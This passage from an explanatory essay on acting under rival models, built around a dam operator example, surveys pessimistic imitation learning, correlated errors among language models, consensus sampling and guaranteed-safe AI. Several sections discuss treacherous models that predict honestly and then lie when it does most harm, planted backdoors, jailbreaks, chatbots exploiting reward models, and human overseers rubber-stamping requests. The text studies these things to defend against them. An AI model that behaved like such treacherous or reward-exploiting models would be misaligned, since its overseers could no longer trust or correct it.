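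The objection applies fully when parties with different beliefs and values recommend the same action and someone else treats their agreement as evidence that the action is good. For example, a company might sincerely endorse a safety rule because it expects the rule never to apply, while its critics sincerely endorse it because they expect it to apply constantly. At most one of these predictions can come true, so a regulator who hears both endorsements has to find out whether the rule would be worth having in either case. Similarly, for the policies that the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams both support, a government could check whether each team would still want a measure if the other team's forecast were right.

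When the parties offer their agreement only as consent, it can authorise the action without showing that the action is wise, but it covers only the people who gave it. The three people at the reservoir can consent to a risk for themselves, but not for the residents of the town below the dam, who haven't agreed to it.

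## What if the models share a mistake or judge harm differently?

If one gate setting beats another under every storm model, the operator can choose it without knowing which model is right, as long as one of them is. Most of the guarantees described so far rest on a similar condition, either that the true model is on the list or that enough of the AI systems are sound.

### An imitator that acts only on agreement

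AI safety researchers have argued about this condition in most detail over a design by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent pursued rewards. The newer one only tries to do what a particular person, the demonstrator, would do, so it keeps a list of models of that person. At each step it does the following:

1. It weights the models by Bayes' rule, using the occasions on which the demonstrator chose the action.
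2. It keeps the heaviest models, using the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail with a fraction $\alpha$ in place of $\theta$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to SafeCommit's.)
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
4. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

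Suppose the imitator has kept three models of a dam operator.

| | Hold the water | Release some | Release a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The imitator holds the water 50% of the time, releases some 20% of the time, and asks the operator the other 30%. It never releases a lot without asking. If any of the three models is true, the imitator takes each action without asking no more often than the operator would take it.

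As with the guardrail, the true model will probably stay on the list forever if the fraction is small enough. If it starts with weight $w$, the probability that it stays forever is at least $1-\alpha/w$.

Cohen and colleagues tried the imitator on a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator picks restaurants for fussy clients who quit once the recommendations clearly don't suit them. The imitator started with about half a million models, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. (Most steps brought no request from a client.)

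The theorem guarantees far less. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking. If the half-million models start with equal weights, that limit is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful in practice. If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$, halving $w$ makes the limit about 16 times larger.

### Does the truth stay near the top?

Cohen presented the design in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a model that predicts the demonstrator well might itself be pursuing a goal. It could predict accurately for years, then make one false prediction when it would do the most harm. Commenters called such models treacherous.

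One commenter doubted that the imitator could ever stop asking. Suppose there are $N$ models with equal weights, one is right, and each of the others makes its false prediction at a different time. Each false model is as accurate as the true one until it makes that prediction, so the imitator can't eliminate it early. The imitator therefore has to ask about $N$ times, or $1/w$, where $w$ is the true model's weight. The commenter thought that $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

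Cohen replied that most wrong models aren't nearly so good. If the imitator first observed a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the models that outweigh the true model to have predicted something else. About 20 such halvings would eliminate a million models. The outcome then depends on how much weight the competent treacherous models have relative to the true model once the others are gone.

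The two disagreed about that ratio. The commenter would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, so the treacherous model would outweigh the honest one by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to lie. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Cohen still thought his view more likely, but said he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

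Another commenter worried that treacherous models could cooperate by copying the demonstrator perfectly until they had pushed the true model off the list, and then all lying at once. Cohen's answer seems right. A model that makes the same predictions as the true model gains no weight relative to it, and if $\alpha$ is low enough, the true model will probably never leave the list. While it stays, if all the other models agree on a lie, the imitator just asks for help.

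The harder objection is that no model on a realistic list is exactly true. Critics expect each model to get different things right. One model of the dam operator might accurately predict how she handles a jammed gate, and another how she responds to calls from the mayor. If the mayor starts calling every day, the first model loses weight and may drop off the list, even if it was the only one that would have been safe when a gate jammed. Cohen thought there would always be a best realistic model among the harmless ones, but the critics replied that which model is best could keep changing. The theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement because it applies only when the list contains the exact truth. Cohen and colleagues accept that including the exact truth is infeasible in many settings, and say they have no general guidance on how to estimate $w$, which designers need to choose $\alpha$.

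A commenter also sketched a rule for two possible actions that doesn't require unanimity. Suppose the treacherous models have a combined starting weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and the truth has at least $\delta$. The system adds up the starting weights of the surviving models that favor each action. It acts if no surviving model disagrees, or if one total exceeds the other by more than $\varepsilon$, since the treacherous models can't account for a gap that large. Otherwise it asks. The number of requests is then roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$, or about 10,000 if $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\delta$ is one in a million. This is far fewer than a million, but someone has to supply both numbers, which the commenter admitted isn't easy.

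### The price of a longer list

The obvious way to make sure the truth is on the list is to keep more models. Let $L$ be the list and $A_m$ the set of actions that model $m$ accepts. The unanimity rule allows

$$A(L)=\bigcap_{m\in L}A_m$$

Adding a model never lowers the coverage, $P(m^*\in L)$, and never enlarges $A(L)$. Suppose the imitator adds a fourth model, in which the operator holds the water with probability 0.1, releases some with probability 0.8 and releases a lot with probability 0.1. The lowest probabilities become 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.3, so the imitator now asks 70% of the time instead of 30%. At the reservoir, a fourth model in which the dam has a crack might accept only releasing a lot. The drought model rejects that, so no action would pass.

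The trade-off is small when a system can check facts before acting. When Akewar and Ranjan lowered the target risk from 10% to 1% in SafeCommit's simulation, the system kept more worlds. Unsafe actions fell from 4.8% to 0.6%, while the average number of checks per task rose only from 0.50 to 0.68.

Extra models also help only if they make different mistakes. One of Cohen's critics pointed out that training the same neural network a hundred times from different random starting points might produce a hundred networks with the same flaw.

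### How often AI systems make the same mistake

Separately built AI systems share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards to compare pairs of systems on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 systems and 14,042 questions, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 systems and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

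Systems from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate systems, even when their companies and architectures differed. One system from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for that in a study of 15 small models that estimated quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between pairs of models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' shared error.

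The important figure for the unanimity rule is how often every system makes the same mistake. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four AI systems answered yes-or-no questions about 10 features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions, or 5.7%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine systems from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The nine systems were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains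 only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's overall accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Larger groups can fail together too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 systems from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of systems predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. The systems may have given different wrong answers, in which case a rule that requires agreement would have caught the mistake.

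Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of systems aren't enough to determine how often all the systems in a group fail at once. Suppose three systems are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are independent. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. If instead the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, any two are still independent, but all three are wrong one time in four.

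### What agreement is worth

Suppose an AI system approves 90% of safe actions and 10% of unsafe ones, and one proposed action in ten is unsafe. Several such systems check each action, and it goes ahead only if they all approve. With probability $c$ they share a single verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two verdicts on actions of the same kind is then $c$, and the chance that all $k$ systems approve an unsafe action is

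$$c\times0.1+(1-c)\times0.1^k$$

The table uses a $c$ of 0.4, close to the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found between judges' errors.

| Checkers | Approve an unsafe action | Approve a safe action | Unsafe share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 90% | 1 in 82 |
| Three independent systems | 0.1% | 73% | 1 in 6,562 |
| Three correlated systems | 4.1% | 80% | 1 in 178 |
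| Nine correlated systems | 4.0% | 59% | 1 in 134 |

Correlation removes most of the benefit of adding a second and third system. Unanimous approval from nine correlated systems is even slightly weaker evidence of safety than unanimous approval from three. Nine independent systems would often disagree even about a safe action, so when all nine agree, they are more likely to be sharing one verdict than when three agree.

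Kohli summarises the loss as the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For the nine judges this is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

Climate models have the same problem, because modelling centres often reuse one another's code. The water agency in Southern California had projections from 21 climate models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would provide only about as much evidence as 2.3 independent models, and agreement among most of them would be much weaker evidence than it looks.

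Choosing systems that work differently helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 systems to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar two systems' replies were in structure by how much better the replies compressed together than apart. After adjusting for length and for how often each character appears, they found that pairs with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the link was modest. Groups of five systems chosen for less similar replies gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Choosing systems whose replies differed in meaning had no such benefit once Tieman and Markou accounted for structure.

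Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a system, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to break its safety rules. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several systems, but a single jailbreak often works on many unrelated systems.

### Verdicts without a shared vocabulary

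Rival models may describe harm in different terms. One reservoir model might predict the height of the river, another the number of flooded homes, and a third the cost to farmers. During a storm, there may not be enough time to convert all three to a common scale.

One way around this is to keep only each model's verdict on each action. The operator can then see that releasing some water is the only action no model rejects, without knowing how any model defines harm.

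SafeCommit does this when it merges worlds with identical verdicts, and Akewar and Ranjan prove that merging never changes which actions pass. With four actions, there are at most 16 sets of verdicts, however many worlds the system started with.

The models still have to share the list of actions. If "release some" means a twentieth of the lake in one model and a fifth in another, their approvals apply to different actions. Each model also needs a source of verdicts. Akewar and Ranjan recommend keeping that source separate from the AI system that proposes the actions, so that a persuasive explanation from the system isn't treated as proof that an action is safe. For an email, the source might check whether the recipient is authorised and whether the attachment is sensitive. Those checks depend on their writer's view of what counts as harm.

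Consensus sampling doesn't need a definition of harm, because its bound on risk holds for any set of unsafe outputs. The systems still have to share a set of possible outputs, and a judgment about which ones are harmful is implicit in the assumption that sound systems rarely produce them. Kalai and colleagues warn that this approach leaves out harm to society and harm that builds up over several interactions. For example, thirty orders to release a little water could each be harmless but together empty the lake.

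Neither approach protects someone whom no model represents. Suppose a family is camping on a gravel bar just below the dam. The three storm models disagree completely about the rain, but they all cover only the lake, the town and the summer water supply, and leave out anyone on the riverbed. Releasing some water is acceptable under every model, but the water sweeps the camp away. Adding ten more weather models wouldn't help, and neither would averaging the models or planning for the worst case. Three sound AI systems that had learned from the dam's past orders would probably all order this release too.

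Akewar and Ranjan suggest auditing a list for missing rejections, which is more useful here than checking how accurately the list describes the world. For each action, the auditor would look for anyone it could hurt and check that at least one listed world rejects it for that reason. This would reveal the danger to the campers if the auditor thought to look below the dam.

### Stating the model and the harm outright

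*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and puts everything in writing. It describes a group of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Anyone can then read the model and notice that it shows the riverbed as empty. If nobody notices, the family will still be in danger even though the proof is valid.

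Sceptics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. To approve code written by an advanced AI system, for example, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a subtle vulnerability, which might take nearly as much ability as the AI system has. To be safe, a model that couldn't tell them apart would have to block all code. Defenders reply that the model needs to cover only what the specification mentions. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate. That works for narrow specifications, but one like "nobody gets hurt" would require modelling nearly everything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such world models as a research goal and says they "remain challenging to construct".

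The British research agency ARIA has been funding work on this idea since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it would no longer pay for a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. General AI systems were improving so fast that he expected they would probably soon have the necessary skills. The programme would instead concentrate on tools for mathematical proof, and his leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with proven security. Software is a sensible place to start because much of what the world model has to describe is already written as code.

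In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann was also less hopeful by May 2026 that countries would soon agree to let powerful AI systems act only through verified gatekeepers. In the programme she describes, a specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. As AI systems take over finding proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people most need to check those. They also involve choices about how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and Ammann treats how to consult the people affected and combine their preferences as an open research problem.

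The programme also plans to check new observations against the world model while a system is running. This could reveal some omissions in time. A camera that showed tents below the dam would raise an alarm if the model predicted an empty riverbed, but not if the model made no prediction about the riverbed.

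## What caution costs, and what happens when no action passes

With a longer list of models or a stricter test of agreement, the operator rejects more actions that would have gone well. Under the original weights of 0.6 on mild rain, 0.1 on heavy rain and 0.3 on drought, holding the water averages 82.5 points and releasing some averages 58.5. Releasing some is the cautious choice, which lowers the average score by 24 points but raises the lowest possible score from 0 to 45.

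The cost depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If mild rain stays twice as likely as drought and heavy rain has probability $h$, releasing some instead of holding gives up about

$$33.3-93.3h$$

points on average. That is 29 points if $h$ is 5%, 5 points if it is 30%, and nothing once it reaches about 36%. An operator who can't narrow $h$ down any further than "5% to 30%" doesn't know whether caution is expensive or cheap.

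Caution sometimes gives up very little reward. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example by Heger in which one plan averages about 311 points but can earn as little as 44 or so with bad luck. Another plan averages about 310 and still earns about 310 with bad luck. Few people would refuse to give up about one point on average to raise the worst result by about 266.

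### The price of robustness

The usual name for this loss comes from *The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. They studied planners who must stay within some limit, such as the amount of water in a lake, but know the relevant numbers only to within a range. An older method guards against every number taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim thought this was usually too cautious, because that rarely happens. In their method, the planner chooses a budget, $\Gamma$, and guards against any $\Gamma$ of the numbers taking their worst values. The price of robustness is how much worse the best plan is with this protection than without it.

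Suppose the reservoir supplies 100 farms. Each should need 10 units of water this month but might need up to 2 more or 2 fewer. A planner who ignores the uncertainty sets aside 1,000 units, and one who guards against the worst case sets aside 1,200. A planner with a budget of $\Gamma$ sets aside $1000+2\Gamma$. If the farms' needs vary independently and are as likely to be above 10 as below it, the chance of running short is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/200}$.

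| Budget ($\Gamma$) | Extra water set aside | Chance of running short, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 61% |
| 20 | 40 | 14% |
| 30 | 60 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 80 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 200 | 0 |

A planner who insists on full protection spends more than twice as much as one who accepts a risk of 0.03%, and the last 120 units add almost no safety.

This works because a hundred separate uncertainties tend to cancel out. It stops working if a heatwave makes all the farms thirsty together, and it doesn't help with the storm, where there is one big uncertainty about which model is right. The operator can still be partly cautious by mixing an action's average score with its lowest score:

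$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{average}+\lambda\times\text{lowest}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, this is the averaging rule, and when $\lambda$ is 1, it is the worst-case rule with no limits on the weights. Holding the water ranks first until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.35, and after that releasing some ranks first. The formula doesn't determine what $\lambda$ should be, but researchers have tested different degrees of pessimism on AI systems.

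### Experiments that vary the pessimism

The earliest results were discouraging. In 1994 Heger proposed a worst-case method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. For each action, the agent keeps its lowest estimate of future reward and never raises it. One unlucky outcome can therefore make the agent avoid an action permanently. Gaskett tested the method in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff, where outcomes depended partly on chance. García and Fernández report that the method was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good, and that the agent never reached its goal.

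Gaskett then tried a compromise, using a parameter, $\beta$, to set how pessimistic the agent is. At 0, the agent assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and at 1, that it will choose the worst. At 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as under Heger's method, although it did sometimes reach the goal. The halfway setting was so close to the extreme because the assumption applies again at each step. An agent that expects to choose well half the time gives itself only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing well ten times in a row.

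Gaskett's agents guarded against bad luck and their own future mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested something closer to a choice between rival models. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a reply. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so the predicted score goes up while the replies get worse. The researchers asked whether five reward models would be harder to exploit than one, and tried several ways to combine the five scores, including the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

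In one test, an AI system wrote up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and reward models were used to choose the best one. A larger reward model then compared the winner with a summary from the same system without this selection. It rated the winner higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had been used, and 90% of the time when the choice was based on the average score from five. Judging each output by its lowest score was worse overall than the other methods. The more cautious methods did slightly better than the average only on this summarising task, and only when the reward models were small.

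The differences between the five reward models mattered more. The 90% came from five that were trained separately from the beginning. Five that shared their early training and differed only in the last stage reached 87.3%. Combining the models didn't help when all five had the same flaw. They all overrated replies written as lists, so the share of such replies rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves something consistent with this result. As the group of reward models grows, their independent errors cancel out, but the chatbot's replies still reflect whatever bias the models share.

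Taking the lowest score also caused a technical problem, because reward models that learn from comparisons between replies may not share a scale. Adding the same number to all of a model's scores for a given question doesn't change its rankings. If one of the five models consistently scored 10 points below the others, it would always supply the minimum, and the other four would not affect the result. Eisenstein and colleagues had to alter the training to put the scores on a common scale. Anyone who applies the worst-case rule to separately built models needs to do something similar.

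### Learning from records alone

Pessimism has done best in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't experiment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why. An agent that can experiment benefits from optimism about unfamiliar options, because trying them brings information. An offline agent with the same optimism will pick options it knows little about, and its mistakes will show up only once people use it. So offline agents usually subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each option's estimated value.

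Suppose an agent estimates from the dam's records that a familiar gate setting is worth 60 points, give or take 2, and that a rarely used setting is worth 70, give or take 20. If the agent subtracts the full uncertainty from each estimate, it compares 58 with 50 and chooses the familiar setting. If the settings are really worth 60 and 70, it gets 10 points fewer than it could have.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic agent loses no more than the amount by which it underestimates the best option, which here is 20 points. The familiar setting is worth at least its pessimistic score of 58, and the agent chose it because that score was higher than the 50 it gave the best setting. The agent can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the records cover well, but it will still avoid a poorly documented option that happens to be excellent.

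The agent's choice also depends on the strength of the penalty. In the example, an agent that subtracts less than about 0.56 times the uncertainty chooses the rare setting. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on several standard tasks, moderate penalties worked best and very small or very large ones could hurt performance, but the exact value made little difference across a broad middle range.

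*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that middle range everywhere. It describes a one-step problem in which, at some level of pessimism, the agent almost certainly chooses wrongly in a situation that appears in the test. If that situation has weight $w$ in the test and the reward at stake is $r$, the agent loses at least $wr$. The loss has no upper limit because $r$ has none. The paper's broader argument is that the structure of an agent's pessimism matters more than the amount.

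*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect of structure can be. The agent in its experiment learned to label handwritten digits, earning 1 point for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one. Instead of choosing a label, it could take an eleventh action, called asking for help, which always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothes and letters, which it had never seen, and counted how often it asked for help.

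The agent represented its uncertainty with about 2,000 neural networks, each with its own estimate of the rewards. In each planning round, it drew some of these networks at random and planned for the worst few. The most cautious version planned for the worst one in 20, while the least cautious used the average.

Caution had little downside on ordinary digits. Every version was right between 96.9% and 99.4% of the time, and even the most cautious one asked for help with fewer than 2% of the images. On clothes, the most cautious version asked for help 29% of the time when it planned for the whole collection of images at once, but 89% of the time when it planned for each image separately. Both methods used the worst one in 20 networks, but the rates differed because a network with the worst estimates for the whole collection may still give a fairly favorable estimate for a particular shoe.

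The agent also had to learn that asking for help was safe. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, or 600 images, more pessimistic agents didn't ask for help more often. The networks hadn't learned that asking reliably gave a reward of 0.25, so a pessimistic agent had no reason to prefer it.

These tasks are small, and the agent was uncertain only about rewards, not about the consequences of its actions. In larger problems, excessive caution is a common complaint. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues write that existing safe exploration methods often produce overly conservative policies. They propose adjusting how conservative an agent is based on its uncertainty.

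### A fourth model of the reservoir

The agent always had some action it could take in these experiments, but the unanimity rule can leave an operator with no permitted action. Suppose an engineer points out that one of the dam's gates may have weakened and could break if moved far. This possibility adds a column to the table.

| Action | Mild rain | Heavy rain | Drought afterwards | Weakened gate | Lowest score |
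|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 90 | 0 | 95 | 30 | 0 |
| Release a lot | 50 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Release some | 65 | 60 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep the standing schedule | 55 | 35 | 50 | 35 | 35 |

Releasing some water is no longer acceptable under every model, and neither is any other action, because none reaches 40 if the gate is weak. The unanimity rule therefore leaves the operator with the default. The worst-case rule now selects the standing schedule, whose lowest score is 35, instead of releasing some water.

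The fourth model hardly changes the results of the other rules. Under it, no action is more than 30 points worse than the best one, so releasing some water is still the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 50 compared with 55 for the schedule. If an operator averages and gives the weakened gate a probability of 1%, the score for holding the water falls from 82.5 to about 82, and the operator still holds it.

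Under the unanimity rule, the model with the weakened gate can veto an action as long as it is on the list, whether its probability is 1% or 50%. Long lists make this worse. If each of 100 models rejected a random 2% of actions, only about 13% of actions would pass all of them.

Evidence often can't rule out the model that blocks an action. "The gate will break the next time anyone moves it" is consistent with the gate never having broken before. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen gives the example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A pessimistic agent that took this seriously would stay off the ferry, and an equally strange model could keep it off the bridge. Anyone can invent a model like this against any action, or against doing nothing, such as one in which the gate will seize up unless someone moves it today.

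### Precaution against inaction

Sunstein, who wrote about judges reaching agreement without a shared theory, found the same difficulty in law. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he criticized the idea that governments should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. He argued that the strong form of this principle forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who requires years of testing for a new drug protects patients from an unsafe one, but other patients may die waiting for a drug that works. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give useful advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

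Sunstein's objection has less force against weaker versions of the principle. A government could guard only against catastrophes, or only against harms that are reasonably likely, and Sunstein later defended a narrow rule for catastrophes. But these versions avoid the paradox by excluding some risks, and someone has to justify excluding them.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case about AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, the public would have been more exposed to other kinds of crime. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar result if governments try to keep capable AI systems from the public. Publicly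 available systems are only months behind the best ones, so a country that relied on restrictions instead of strengthening its defences would soon be unprepared.

They don't claim that inaction is safe either. They think AI may give attackers an advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk. They also accept that restrictions can give defenders more time. They prefer resilience, which includes testing those institutions' defences and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they admit that the US government has been slow to fund it. If that continues, the choice may be between restrictions and doing very little, which would make the case against restrictions weaker than they suggest.

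### When the default fails too

The standing schedule scores 35 under heavy rain, below the required 40, so it was already unacceptable before anyone mentioned the gate. An operator who falls back on it is exempting it from the threshold they apply to every other action.

This exception can make an unacceptable result more likely. Suppose the weakened gate has a probability of 1%, and the operator scales down the other weights to make room for it. Releasing some water then has a 1% chance of an unacceptable result. The schedule has a chance of almost 11%, because it fails under heavy rain as well. The unanimity rule is meant to be cautious, but here it leads the operator to choose the action that is about eleven times as likely to fail. An operator might still reasonably choose the schedule because it never scores below 35, while releasing some water scores 20 if the gate breaks. But the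 operator should compare the two failures before deciding and not assume that the default is safe.

Cohen argues that an agent hampered by too much pessimism at least fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This holds when the agent's default is harmless, such as not sending an email, but not when it controls a dam in a storm or a car on a motorway, where doing nothing can cause harm.

### Ways out

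The operator has at least six ways to get past the fourth model, and each depends on something that may not be true.

| Way out | What the operator does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop improbable models | Ignores the weakened gate and releases some | The weights can tell a far-fetched model from a rare but real danger |
| Lower the standard | Accepts 35 points and keeps the schedule | A score of 35 is bearable |
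| Guard only against named harms | Rules out anything that could flood the town, then averages | Someone can name every harm that matters |
| Prefer reversible steps | Holds the water for now and waits for the next forecast | There is still time, and the gate will open later |
| Run a check | Inspects the gate, then releases some if it is sound | The check is quick, cheap and reliable |
| Ask a person | Does what an engineer decides | Someone competent answers in time |

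**Dropping improbable models** is the most common remedy. In the same year as his worst-case method, Heger proposed a version in which the agent ignores results whose probability falls below a chosen level. This works well if the troublesome model is much less likely than the dangers the operator cares about. With the gate at 1% and heavy rain at nearly 10%, a cut-off of 5% removes only the gate. But if the engineer puts the gate at 12%, heavy rain falls to 8.8%, and any cut-off that removes the gate also removes heavy rain.

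Discarding far-fetched models also weakens the safety guarantees that made pessimism attractive, because Cohen and Hutter's result depends on the agent keeping a model that predicts the disaster. No cut-off can remove every far-fetched model and keep every model that correctly predicts an unlikely disaster, because the two kinds can look exactly alike until the disaster happens.

**Lowering the standard** sounds like a separate remedy, but it leads back to the worst-case rule. If the operator lowers the standard from 40 one point at a time, the schedule is the first action to pass, at 35. This will always happen, because the highest standard that any action can meet under every model is

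$$\max_a\ \min_i\ u(a,m_i)$$

which is the score that the worst-case rule maximises. Releasing some doesn't pass until the standard falls to 20. The operator has to decide whether 35 points is really tolerable, and that is a question about the town's welfare that no forecast can answer.

**Guarding only against named harms** means being pessimistic about some questions and averaging over the rest. Suppose the town floods only if the operator holds the water through heavy rain. The operator rules out holding, compares the averages of the other three actions, and releases some of the water. Cohen's proposal to make an agent pessimistic about lying, but not about ferries, works the same way. But this approach gives the agent no special protection against a harm that nobody named.

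**Preferring reversible steps** lets the operator put off the decision. Holding water in the lake for a few hours keeps more options open than releasing it, because released water can't be brought back. García and Fernández describe a formal version by Moldovan and Abbeel, in which an agent considers only policies that let it return to its starting point with a chosen probability. A helicopter, for example, can't return from a crash. But the agent needs a world model to judge whether it can return, and rival models may disagree about that too. The operator can wait until tomorrow to open the gate if it is sound, but that may be too late if it is weak.

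### Paying for a check

Inspecting the gate deals with the disagreement directly. Suppose an inspection shows that the gate is sound. This rules out the fourth model, but every score falls by 5 points because the inspection uses time and staff.

| Action, after the inspection | Mild rain | Heavy rain | Drought afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 85 | −5 | 90 |
| Release a lot | 45 | 85 | 5 |
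| Release some | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Keep the standing schedule | 50 | 30 | 45 |

A partial release scores 40 at worst, so it just passes. If the inspection had lowered the score by 6 points, the operator would still have had no acceptable action, even with the fourth model ruled out.

The operator may also find that the gate is weak. The best available score is then 30, for the schedule, and no action passes. The operator has given up 5 points to learn that the danger is real, which is still useful if it leads to an action that isn't in the table, such as clearing the streets below the dam.

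Let $q$ be the probability that the gate is weak. An operator who would otherwise keep to the schedule gains 2 points on average from the inspection if the gate is sound, since releasing some then averages 53.5 and the schedule would have averaged 51.5. If the gate is weak, the operator loses the 5 points. The inspection therefore raises the average as long as

$$2(1-q)>5q$$

which means as long as $q$ is below about 29%.

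An operator who averages would never order this inspection. That operator already plans to hold the water and would switch to the schedule only if the gate were weak. In that case the schedule scores 5 points more than holding, which only offsets the points lost to the inspection. People who disagree about how cautious to be will therefore disagree about which facts are worth finding out, even if they agree on every number in the table.

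When no action passes, running good checks is the most attractive option if they exist, as they do in SafeCommit's simulation, because the operator doesn't have to weaken the standard or ignore a model. But when consensus sampling abstains, there may be no fact to check.

### When asking a person fails

Asking a person is the usual last resort, but it fails if there isn't enough time. The dispatching software in Ningbo updates its advice every five minutes. If it asked for help with 30% of its updates, as the imitator of the dam operator did when it kept three models, someone would have to answer a request about every 17 minutes, day and night.

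It also fails if nobody competent is available. An engineer who has never seen the gate may know no more than the AI system does, and one who relies on the same forecasts will repeat the same mistakes. How the AI system asks matters too. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it unaided. So it is safer for an agent to ask "What would you do?" and let the mentor do it than to ask the mentor to approve a complicated plan.

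Too many requests can overwhelm even a good expert. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks for help with 2% of them, the upper limit for Mohammedalamen and colleagues' cautious agent on familiar digits. At three minutes each, those 200 requests take ten hours. If conditions changed and every case became as unfamiliar as the pictures of clothes, an agent that asked 89% of the time would send 8,900 requests a day. Requests increase when something unusual is happening, which is also when experts are busiest. The experts may then start approving requests without reading them, and the AI system could not detect this.

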